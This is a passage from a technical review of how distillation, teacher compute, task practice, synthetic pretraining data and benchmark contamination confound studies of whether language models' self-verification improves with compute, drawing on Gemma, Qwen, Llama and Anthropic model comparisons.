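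*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also finds more "metacognitive awareness" in a distilled model than in one trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone. In *ReJump* (2025), distilled models verified more than their base models, and their reasoning resembled the teacher's, but they had a lower success rate, which apparently means that a smaller share of the solutions they tried were right. They still answered more problems correctly because they tried more solutions and varied them more. Distillation may therefore pass on the habit of checking more easily than accurate reasoning.

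Most of the Qwen3 models had larger teachers, so some of the checking phrases that Lu and colleagues counted in Qwen3's solutions could be imitation.

A teacher can also improve a student's verification indirectly, by making the student better at solving problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with its base model, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. The distilled model consistently solved more problems, which the paper attributes to reasoning patterns learned from the teacher. Better problem solvers tend to be better verifiers, so a student's verification score could rise even if the teacher's text contained no checks.

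### Which models had teachers

Developers differ in which sizes they distil and at what stage.

| Family | Sizes with a teacher | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2B and 9B, but not 27B | Teacher's probabilities in pretraining |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | 1B and 3B | Pruning, then teachers' probabilities in pretraining |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Teacher's probabilities in pretraining, more distillation in post-training |
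| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B | Teacher's text and probabilities in post-training |
| Ministral 3 (2026) | All sizes | Pruning, then teacher's probabilities in pretraining |

Training changed between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which affects how a chart of the family should be read. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), every Gemma 3 size learned from a teacher's probabilities for 256 sampled tokens at each position, whereas the largest Gemma 2 model learned from ordinary text. Even that model may have had a teacher during fine-tuning, because a larger model wrote most of the responses used to fine-tune Gemma 2.

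Qwen3's 32B and 235B-A22B models were the teachers for the smaller Qwen3 models. Testing only base models removes the effect of this distillation, but Qwen3's base models were also trained on text from other models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining data that includes trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code written by Qwen2.5 models.

Lu and colleagues tested five Qwen3 sizes before and after post-training, probably the dense models from 0.6B to 14B. If so, all five were trained by larger teachers in post-training, and the results are mainly evidence about distillation.

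Pruning also hides compute, because the student starts with part of a larger model's weights. Meta's two small Llama 3.2 models are usually described as pruned from Llama 3.1 8B and then trained on probabilities from the 8B and 70B models. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral repeatedly pruned and distilled Mistral Small 3.1 Base into smaller models.

An extreme case is Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which keeps half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), it was then distilled on about 94 billion tokens, which is roughly 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its parent used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, over 300 times as much. The pruned model scores 23.9% on GSM8K, about half its parent's score but twice the score Song and colleagues measured for Llama-2 7B, which was trained with 37 times the compute used for the distillation. The two tests may have used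 different settings, but the pruned model would clearly look extraordinary on a chart that counted only its distillation tokens.

### Where a student belongs on the compute axis

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add the teacher's costs to the usual compute formula. With two operations per parameter to process a token, their total is

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T.

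Here N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they were trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to produce the teacher's probabilities, and the third is the compute used to pretrain the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues include or leave out the last two terms depending on whether the teacher already exists and whether its outputs can be reused.

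Gemma 2 shows how much this choice matters. The 2B, 9B and 27B models were trained on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, respectively. The Gemma 2 report implies that the 27B model taught the 9B model, and we assume here that it also taught the 2B model.

| What counts | 2B (FLOP) | 9B (FLOP) | 27B (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Plus the teacher's outputs | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
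| Plus half the teacher's pretraining | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Plus all the teacher's pretraining | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The 2B model's compute increases 93-fold from the first row to the last, and in the last row both students have more compute than the 27B model. If the 9B model scored 10 points higher than the 2B model on a verification test, the gain per tenfold increase in compute would be 8, 12, 48 or 81 points, depending on the row.

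The right row to use depends on the question. A company that already owns the teacher needs only the first two terms to work out how much compute another student would take. Someone asking how much compute it took to produce the student's abilities would want all three, but would struggle to decide where to stop counting, since the teacher may have learned from earlier models too. Qwen3, for example, was trained partly on text from Qwen2.5.

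Dividing the teacher's pretraining compute among its students avoids counting it twice, but the resulting share is a poor causal variable. If Google trained eight more students with the same teacher, the 2B model's share would fall from a half to a tenth, even though the model itself would be unchanged.

There is also a problem with adding the terms together at all, because an operation in the teacher doesn't have the same effect as one in the student. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a law of the form

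L_S = L_T + m · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ.

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, and A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. The factor m depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. The teacher's size and training tokens matter only through L_T. Improving the teacher helps the student at first, but eventually makes it worse because the student can no longer imitate the teacher well. Extra teacher compute can therefore harm a student, and no sum of FLOP can represent that harm.

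The experiments suggest a range for the student's equivalent compute. Up to a threshold that depends on the student's size, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training if the teacher's pretraining compute isn't counted. If it is counted, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a lower loss. So below the threshold, a student performs like an ordinary model of its size trained with more compute than the student's own training used, but less than the total including the teacher's pretraining. For Gemma 2 2B, that could be anywhere between 2.4 × 10²² and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the law extends to it. This range is for predicting text, and the equivalent compute for verification could be different.

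In a study of self-verification, it is probably best to plot results against the student's own compute and record the teacher as a separate variable, or to exclude distilled models.

### How distillation changes the slope

Distilling only the small members of a family, as in Gemma 2, flattens the family's curve. If distillation raised the relative gaps of the 2B and 9B models by 4 points and left the 27B model's gap unchanged, the fitted slope would fall by 1.8 points per tenfold increase in the models' own compute. A true slope of 6.5 points, the average within Song and colleagues' families, would then be measured as 4.7. Their sample contains none of the families in the table of teachers, so this flattening affects newer comparisons more than theirs.

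Distilling every model size might not change the slope. The Gemma team trained models with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, with and without a 7B teacher, and measured their perplexity (lower is better). The teacher lowered perplexity by 2 at every size, from 23, 19 and 17 to 21, 17 and 15. Busbridge and colleagues found less even gains. Distillation beat ordinary training for all their students with 198 million parameters, but for those with 1.82 billion it did so only when the teacher was trained with 10²¹ FLOP. Using one teacher for a whole family could therefore still help the smaller models more and flatten the slope.

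Differences between model generations can raise or lower the slope when the generations are fitted together. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B scores 75.6% on MATH, while Gemma 2 27B scores 55.6% with about 22 times as much pretraining compute of its own. The next table shows straight-line fits to the published MATH scores, counting only each model's own pretraining compute.

| Models in the sample | Rise in MATH score per tenfold compute (points) |
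|---|---|
| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2: 9B, 27B; Gemma 3: 1B, 4B | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B; Gemma 3: 12B, 27B | 32.1 |

Within each generation, the slope is about 15 to 17 points. Combining large old models with small new ones almost eliminates it, and combining small old models with large new ones doubles it. These scores measure problem solving, and the generations differ in more than distillation, since Gemma 3 also had a new post-training recipe with rewards for correct mathematics. But the slope in a chart that pooled verification scores across generations would also depend on which models were included.

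Some new generations shift the curve less. The Qwen3 report finds that its base models perform about as well overall as Qwen2.5 models with roughly twice the parameters. Qwen3 was trained on twice as many tokens, so the matched models took similar compute to train. Qwen3-4B took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, for example, and Qwen2.5-7B took 7.6 × 10²³. Qwen3 is ahead mainly in science, mathematics and coding, subjects that many verification studies use.

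### Evidence from matched models

No study seems to have compared self-verification in a distilled model and an otherwise identical model trained without a teacher. The Gemma team trained a suitable pair of 2B models on 500 billion tokens each. The model trained without a teacher averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the one trained with a 7B teacher averaged 67.7. The team reports only benchmark performance, so the comparison shows that a teacher can improve a model's abilities at a fixed size and token count, but not whether the model judges its own answers better.

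Busbridge and colleagues measured calibration only for next-token prediction. Students with 198 million parameters were well calibrated when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Those that learned only from its most likely token were overconfident, and more training made their calibration worse. This matches the example in which a 70% verdict became 100%. These results provide little evidence about verification, especially since most of the models in the study performed near chance on GSM8K.

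Results for question answering are mixed. In *FIRST* (2024), two distilled Llama models with 7 billion parameters had calibration errors of 9.4% and 10.9% on a commonsense test, similar to models with ordinary fine-tuning. A distilled OpenLlama model was worse calibrated than its fine-tuned counterparts on a set of yes-or-no questions. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) found that students were better calibrated than ordinary models on translation and on recognising names in text, but each teacher combined the predictions of several models.

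A student can also copy a level of confidence that is justified only for its teacher. If a teacher reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, a student that copies this confidence but is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a version of this problem in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees helpful material, such as the correct solution. That material justifies the teacher's confidence, but the student has to answer without it.

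Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and tool use with two distillation methods. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. They conclude that distillation made overconfidence worse, but in their figures accuracy rose more than confidence in all eight, so the gap between the two shrank. With one method, Qwen3-8B's confidence on science questions rose from 89.7% to 97.2%, while its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%.

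Discrimination improved in some cases and fell sharply in another. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after training. Even with half credit for ties, AUROC after training can't have been above 0.085 + 0.915/2, or about 0.54, so the model's stated confidence had become almost useless for finding its errors, although its accuracy had risen by about three points.

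It is unclear how general this mechanism is. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) finds that in mathematics, seeing the reference solution barely changes the teacher's token probabilities, so the student would have little unjustified confidence to copy. A teacher can also pass on better judgement if the training targets it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a stronger teacher to correct a small model's estimates of its own reliability as it writes, and reports that this helps the small model decide which claims to commit to.

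Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no stronger teacher. They had the student attempt each question several times and trained it to report its own success rate instead of the teacher's confidence. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's ranking score rose to 0.555. They then trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B both ways. With ordinary self-distillation, average confidence stayed close to 100% at every size, but with the success rate as the target, it rose with accuracy. A plot of stated confidence against pretraining compute would therefore be flat for the first set of models and rising for the second, although both sets had the same pretraining.

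## Experiments on what the training data contained

Models with the same pretraining compute may have seen very different numbers of solved problems, graded exercises and exam questions, and developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to measure the difference. Researchers have therefore studied the effect of training data in other ways, mostly by training a model further on known data and testing it again.

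### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the effect of training on data that resembles a benchmark's task but doesn't contain its test items. They call this training on the test task and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining text or choose a data mix because it raises benchmark scores.

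The study tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It compared models trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention such data. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models almost vanished on both tests. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, as if the newer ones had already received most of this training.

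A simplified version of their causal model shows what the fine-tuning achieves. Let N be 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and let T be the amount of task practice, which nobody can observe. Leaving out noise,

accuracy = a(C) + ψ·N + γ·T, where T = b(C) + φ·N.

At equal compute, newer models lead by ψ + γφ, where γφ is the part due to extra practice. If fine-tuning brings every model to the same amount of practice, T, only ψ remains.

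| Newer models' advantage at equal compute (points) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before the common fine-tuning | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Part due to task practice, γφ (standard error) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Everything else, ψ (standard error) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The first row comes from a slightly different regression, so the parts don't add up exactly. The GSM8K result has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a remaining difference of about 6 points in either direction is still possible.

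The method works only if practice has diminishing returns. Suppose *n* thousand examples add 20·n/(n + 50) points, and a newer model has seen 200,000 examples while an older one has seen none. The newer model starts 16 points ahead. After both models train on 600,000 more examples, its lead is 0.4 points. If every example added the same amount, the lead would still be 16 points.

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the older models on the practice material for one pass. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models outperformed older ones, and further training of both groups removed the difference. The copies and originals had the same pretraining, so the practice must have caused the copies' advantage.

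The method worked less well on some harder tests. The newer models' lead shrank by only a third on MATH's most difficult problems and by 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice material was too different from these tests. For example, MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant, though it may not be zero.

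### What equal practice would mean for verification

The study measured how well models answer questions, but models can also practise verification tests. One of its experiments is especially relevant because it changed only the question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. Newer models were well ahead when the same questions came with lettered options. Choosing between "Correct" and "Incorrect" is a similar format, so newer models may look like better verifiers partly because they have had more practice with such questions.

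Practice could explain much of the difference between two models in Song and colleagues' GSM8K data. Qwen-1.5 4B did much better than Llama-2 7B, with a relative gap of 6.92% compared with 0.39%, even though it was pretrained with less compute. Using the token counts that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list, the Qwen model took 5.8 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain and the Llama model 8.4 × 10²². When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared these two families, Qwen-1.5 was clearly ahead on both benchmarks before the common fine-tuning, but not after it. Its advantage in self-verification might also disappear after such fine-tuning, though the models might need equal practice at judging answers as well as at producing them.

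Chen and colleagues' verification training is a small version of this adjustment, and it more than halved the 7B model's advantage over the 1.5B model. Both models came from the same family, so the result doesn't show whether models from different families would converge.

Lack of practice can also hide an ability in small models. On MMLU, the older models scored near chance until about 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice examples each, they began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a straight line in log compute explained 95% of the variance in accuracy, up from 63%. The smallest models in Song and colleagues' study, which gained nothing from checking their own answers, might gain something after practice at verification.

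However, holding practice equal can remove part of the effect of compute. In the equations, the term b(C) lets practice increase with compute. If a developer doubles the number of training tokens without changing the mix, the model trains on twice as many worked problems. That extra practice is a mediator, so the slope adjusted for practice measures only the effect of compute that doesn't come through practice.

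### Instruction data inside base models

Testing only base models, as Song and colleagues did, removes the post-training stage, but pretraining can include the same kinds of data. The Qwen reports describe several examples:

| Series | Relevant pretraining data |
|---|---|
| Qwen | Instruction data |
| Qwen2 | Instruction data for many tasks, and text written by Qwen models |
| Qwen2.5 | Mathematics, code and factual text written by Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct |
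| Qwen3 | Text written by Qwen2.5 models, and scanned documents that Qwen2.5 cleaned up |

*Qwen Technical Report* (2023) states that instruction data was included to improve performance with few or no examples in the prompt. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives much the same reason and adds instruction-following. Both abilities help in a verification test, where the model has to understand a request for a verdict and give it in the right form. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), post-trained Qwen2 models also scored and filtered the pretraining text, so their judgements influenced what the next base models learned from.

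Comparing a base model with its chat version can understate how much instruction data matters, because the base model may already have seen some in pretraining. Suppose such data can raise a verification score by 10 points in total, and a base model gained 7 of them in pretraining. The comparison would show an improvement of only 3 points. For a model family with no instruction data in pretraining, it could show the full 10, even if both families' chat models were equally good.

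Like Qwen3, a model trained on text written by larger models also draws on the compute used to train those models. Pretraining Qwen2.5 0.5B took about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, assuming the 18 trillion tokens usually quoted for the series. Qwen2-72B, one of the models that generated its synthetic text, took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 56 times as much.

Synthetic pretraining data has since become common. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rephrasing web pages. The two smaller Trinity models trained on the same mix of 10 trillion tokens, while the largest trained on 17 trillion tokens from a different mix, so comparing the largest with either smaller model would vary the data as well as the size.

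A similar problem with Qwen2 directly affects Song and colleagues' results. Its 0.5B model trained on a 12-trillion-token dataset, while the other dense models trained on about 7 trillion tokens. From the 0.5B to the 1.5B model, compute rises by only 75%, but the relative gap rises from 1.58% to 9.96%, or about 34 points per tenfold increase in compute. From 1.5B to 72B, the rate is under 3 points. The first jump may simply reflect how little a 0.5B model can do, but the dataset also changed at that step. Correcting the token count raises the slope for the whole family only from 5.3 to 5.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, but it doesn't correct for any difference in the text itself.

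### Giving Llama the habit of checking

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) changed a model's checking behaviour by changing its training data. They first trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

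Another language model checked solutions from Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B for four behaviours: checking results, abandoning failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four more often than either Llama model. Llama-3.1-70B took about 19 times as much compute to pretrain as Qwen-2.5-3B, based on the commonly cited totals of 15 trillion training tokens for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen. It showed the behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B, so scale probably helped, but not enough to make up for whatever Qwen had learned from its data.

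To test whether these behaviours caused the difference in learning, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did about as well as Qwen. Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers worked equally well, provided they showed the same behaviours. Training on empty reasoning, or on meaningless placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

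That fine-tuning used Countdown puzzles, so it could have taught Llama something specific to the game. A second experiment used general mathematical web pages instead. Gandhi and colleagues selected one set of pages rich in the four behaviours and another with almost none, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both as questions with reasoning and answers. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen's improvement at Countdown after further pretraining on the first set, but improved only a little after the same amount of training on the second.

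This comparison avoids several problems with comparing released models. Both versions of Llama had the same original pretraining and the same reinforcement learning, and both learned from text that a larger model had rewritten. The added text was about a millionth of the 9 trillion tokens usually quoted for Llama-3.2-3B, so it added practically nothing to pretraining compute.

The result also shows why giving two models the same post-training doesn't remove the influence of their earlier data. Reinforcement learning rewards what a model already does in some of its successful attempts, so a model that hardly ever checks its work gets little reward for checking. Fine-tuning on examples avoids this limit because the examples already contain the checking.

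The study measured how often models checked their answers, not how often they were right to accept or reject them. Checking is also unusually easy in Countdown, where a player only has to work out the expression and compare it with the target. A model could learn the habit from such text and still approve most of its errors in a long proof. The counts can also be misleading. Later in training, Qwen largely stopped writing comments such as "too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the right one, so a count of checking phrases would show a decline even though Qwen was still testing its answers.

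### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Exposure to data affects verification differently when the question is factual. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts that no model could have seen before, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They fine-tuned models of two sizes from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on ten wordings of every fact. The training text contained only statements. They then tested whether each model could supply a fact, confirm a true version of it and reject a false one.

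In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could tell whether a given drug cured a disease but couldn't name the cure when asked. With more training, most models learned to do both, although Phi-4 Mini's generation never fully matched its verification. The larger models generally learned faster. The training loss fell steadily, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

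Exposure can therefore open and close the gap even if the model gets no better at reasoning about answers. Suppose a fact appears twice in every trillion training tokens, and a model needs to see it 5 times to verify it and 20 times to recall it:

| Training tokens (trillions) | Times seen | Can verify | Can recall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | No | None |
| 5 | 10 | Yes | No | Open |
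| 15 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Closed |

Longer training opens a gap between verifying a fact and recalling it, then closes it. A developer could also close the gap at 5 trillion tokens, with the same compute, by tripling the share of text that contains the fact. The order of the text also matters. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to recall the original ones but remained much better at verifying them. A model might therefore show a gap on a fact that appears only early in pretraining, but not if the same fact appeared near the end.

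This kind of gap might not show up in Song and colleagues' measure, which is zero on any question the model never answers correctly. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions because the models had seen those facts often enough to recall as well as verify them. That explanation fits the questions the models answered correctly. But even the best model got more than half of the questions wrong, and on many of those it may have produced no correct answer to select, even if it would have recognised one.

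The two abilities also differ when a fact changes. Davidson and colleagues taught models one answer, then trained them on statements that gave a new answer without saying the old one was wrong. The models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. Such a model has a high *f* when someone else suggests the outdated answer, but its self-verification score may suffer less because it seldom gives that answer itself.

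The models learned these facts through fine-tuning, and pretraining might work differently. As a partial check, Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which people write about to different extents. The models tended to recall and verify old, little-discussed events worst and recent, widely covered ones well. At intermediate levels of coverage, they tended to verify better than they recalled. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, and when checking scores it accepted 80% of correct ones and 12% of false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, discarding the ones it rejected would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%, but models are often more lenient towards their own mistakes.

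The smaller versions of these models, which Davidson and colleagues treat as distilled, had wider gaps. They rarely knew an answer that the larger version didn't, and they remained better at accepting true statements (*t*) than at rejecting false ones (*f*). It is hard to attribute these results to distillation itself, because small models have less capacity for facts and the companies disclose little about their training. But the wider gap isn't a sign of better verification, since the smaller models recalled fewer facts and also judged them less accurately.

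### When the model has seen the test

Contamination is more direct than practice because the training data contains the benchmark questions or their answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first part of a mathematics problem and asking them to continue. The table gives the share of problems for which a model saw the first 60% of the question and reproduced the rest exactly.

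| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. The sharp drop on them is strong evidence that the models' training data contained many of the older questions, because skill at mathematics wouldn't let a model reproduce the exact wording of a problem's missing part.

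Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. This is weaker evidence that Qwen had memorised the answers, because a model that can reconstruct a question could then solve it without having seen the answer. Wu and colleagues think the training data probably included solutions, since they found Qwen's reasoning on these problems coherent and complete, but a model capable of solving the problems itself might produce similar reasoning.

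MATH-500 is a subset of the MATH test questions that Song and colleagues used for Qwen-2.5, so contamination could affect those results. Wu and colleagues didn't report their contamination test for GSM8K, which provides most of the evidence for a compute trend.

Memorised answers can raise or lower a self-verification score. If a model has memorised the answer to a question, it can accept or reject a solution by comparing the final number, without following the reasoning. But if it always recalls that answer when solving the problem, it makes no mistakes on it, so filtering its solutions can't improve its accuracy.

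Take a model that gets every question right half the time and judges answers with t = 0.8 and f = 0.6. Now suppose it has memorised something about a fifth of the questions:

| Effect on the memorised questions | Accuracy (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| It always gives the right answer | 60 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| It gives the right answer 80% of the time and judges perfectly | 56 | 9.7 | 31.4 |

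The second row counts questions the model always answers correctly as having a relative gap of zero. On the other four fifths of the questions, the model's judgement is the same in every row. Yet memorisation lowers the relative gap in one case and more than doubles it in the other. The increase is plausible if a model needs less exposure to recognise an answer than to produce it, as in Davidson and colleagues' experiments with facts.

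Contamination could also create a false trend with compute. A larger model may well memorise more of the same leaked text, and a model trained for longer may see it more often. If that raises the relative gap, compute has increased the score without making the model better at judging answers to new problems. If newer developers have more leaked text in their data, contamination is a confounder instead. Wu and colleagues' main comparison involved models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about how memorisation changes with size.

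Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or favoured a wrong answer that the model often gave. Much of the improvement came from learning the answer format. So if a model improves on MATH-500 after training on its own verdicts, that is not good evidence that the verdicts were informative, since random ones might have improved it too.

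Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They conclude that contamination explains the gains from bad rewards on MATH-500. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of contamination, because the new problems were long calculations rather than competition mathematics, and the rewards gave partial credit for close answers. New competition problems with the original reward rule would have been a better control.

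### Verification on new problems

A model can't rely on memorised answers to problems written after it was trained. In their training experiment, Chen and colleagues tested on AIME 2025, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models they started from, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that two other Qwen2.5 models had memorised it. But the trained 1.5B model got only about one more answer right on that test by using its verdicts, which is very weak evidence.

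Wu and colleagues' problem generator could provide a much larger test. It can produce any number of calculations with 1 to 20 steps, and a program can compute the answers, which avoids faulty answer keys. Researchers could compare models on problems of the same length, or give each model problems that it solves about half the time. But checking a calculation mostly means doing it again, so the results might not apply to proofs or essays.

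Testing models on new questions doesn't equalise how much they have practised that type of question. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, restricts access to its test items, and MuSR, a reasoning test, was fairly new when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it, so contamination was unlikely in both cases. Newer models still did significantly better than older ones with the same compute. Once every model had trained on the same multiple-choice questions, the difference was at most 0.2 points. A new verification benchmark could similarly favour models whose training included many requests to mark an answer right or wrong.

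## Checkpoints and models trained to one recipe

Two designs come closer to changing only compute than any described so far. In a size series, one developer trains models with different numbers of parameters on the same text, by the same methods, so comparing them shows the effect of adding parameters. In a checkpoint series, researchers test copies of one model that its developer saved at different points in pretraining, which shows the effect of more training text.

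### What each design holds fixed

In a good size series, the models share a data mix, a token count and a date, so newer data or a longer run can't explain why the large models do better. Because the token count is fixed, ten times the compute means ten times the parameters. The developer still has to adjust settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

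Successive checkpoints also share an architecture, a parameter count and a random seed, but they differ in more than compute. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run and may switch to a different data mix. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps and brought the learning rate down to zero over the last 10,000. A checkpoint from step 90,000 has 90% of the finished model's compute but none of the final reduction in learning rate, which often improves a model noticeably. A developer who had planned to stop at 90,000 steps would have lowered the rate earlier and probably got a better model than that checkpoint.

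Checkpoints from one run are also not independent, because each is the result of training the previous one further. Testing twenty of them shows in detail how that run progressed but gives little evidence of how a run with another seed would have gone.

### Four sizes from one laboratory

The early evidence that larger models are better at checking their own answers comes from Anthropic. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. By the usual formula, the smallest took 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and the largest 2.7 × 10²³, or 65 times as much. The models answered trivia questions, supplied the last word of a passage, did arithmetic, solved GSM8K problems and wrote short programs. The researchers then showed each model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability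 the model assigned to "True", which they call P(True).

Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. The largest model's answers with P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with size. Kadavath and colleagues take this to mean that verification improves faster than generation.

The growing advantage is weaker evidence than it looks because it is measured as an absolute gap. On hard tasks, where even the largest model is often wrong, an absolute gap grows with accuracy even if the models' ability to judge their answers stays the same.

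The Brier score, another of their measures, has the opposite problem. It is the average squared difference between P(True) and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that is right 2% of the time and always gives a P(True) of 2% scores 0.02, although its P(True) doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right half the time, and gives 80% for every correct answer and 20% for every wrong one, scores worse, at 0.04. Brier scores didn't fall with model size on the programming test. Kadavath and colleagues say this is because the small models' programs were almost always wrong, which made a low score easy to get.

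Comparing answers written by models of different sizes supports the claim better. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model. So the larger models were better at checking their own answers even though those answers were harder to judge. Song and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues later found the same pattern in other models.

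The result also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved on short answers when the prompt included five of the model's answers to the same question, but this helped less with programs and GSM8K solutions. A model that sees five answers can also score well by favouring the most common one, without checking any of them.

The series varies only size, so it can't show what longer training would do. It has one run per size, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because Anthropic didn't release the models. Still, all four were base models trained with the same setup, which rules out most of the confounds in comparisons of released models.

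Kadavath and colleagues also compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. Model A trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The two had roughly equal ability. The researchers fine-tuned each to predict, before answering, whether a given model would get a trivia question right:

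| Starting model | AUROC for predicting A's successes | AUROC for predicting B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

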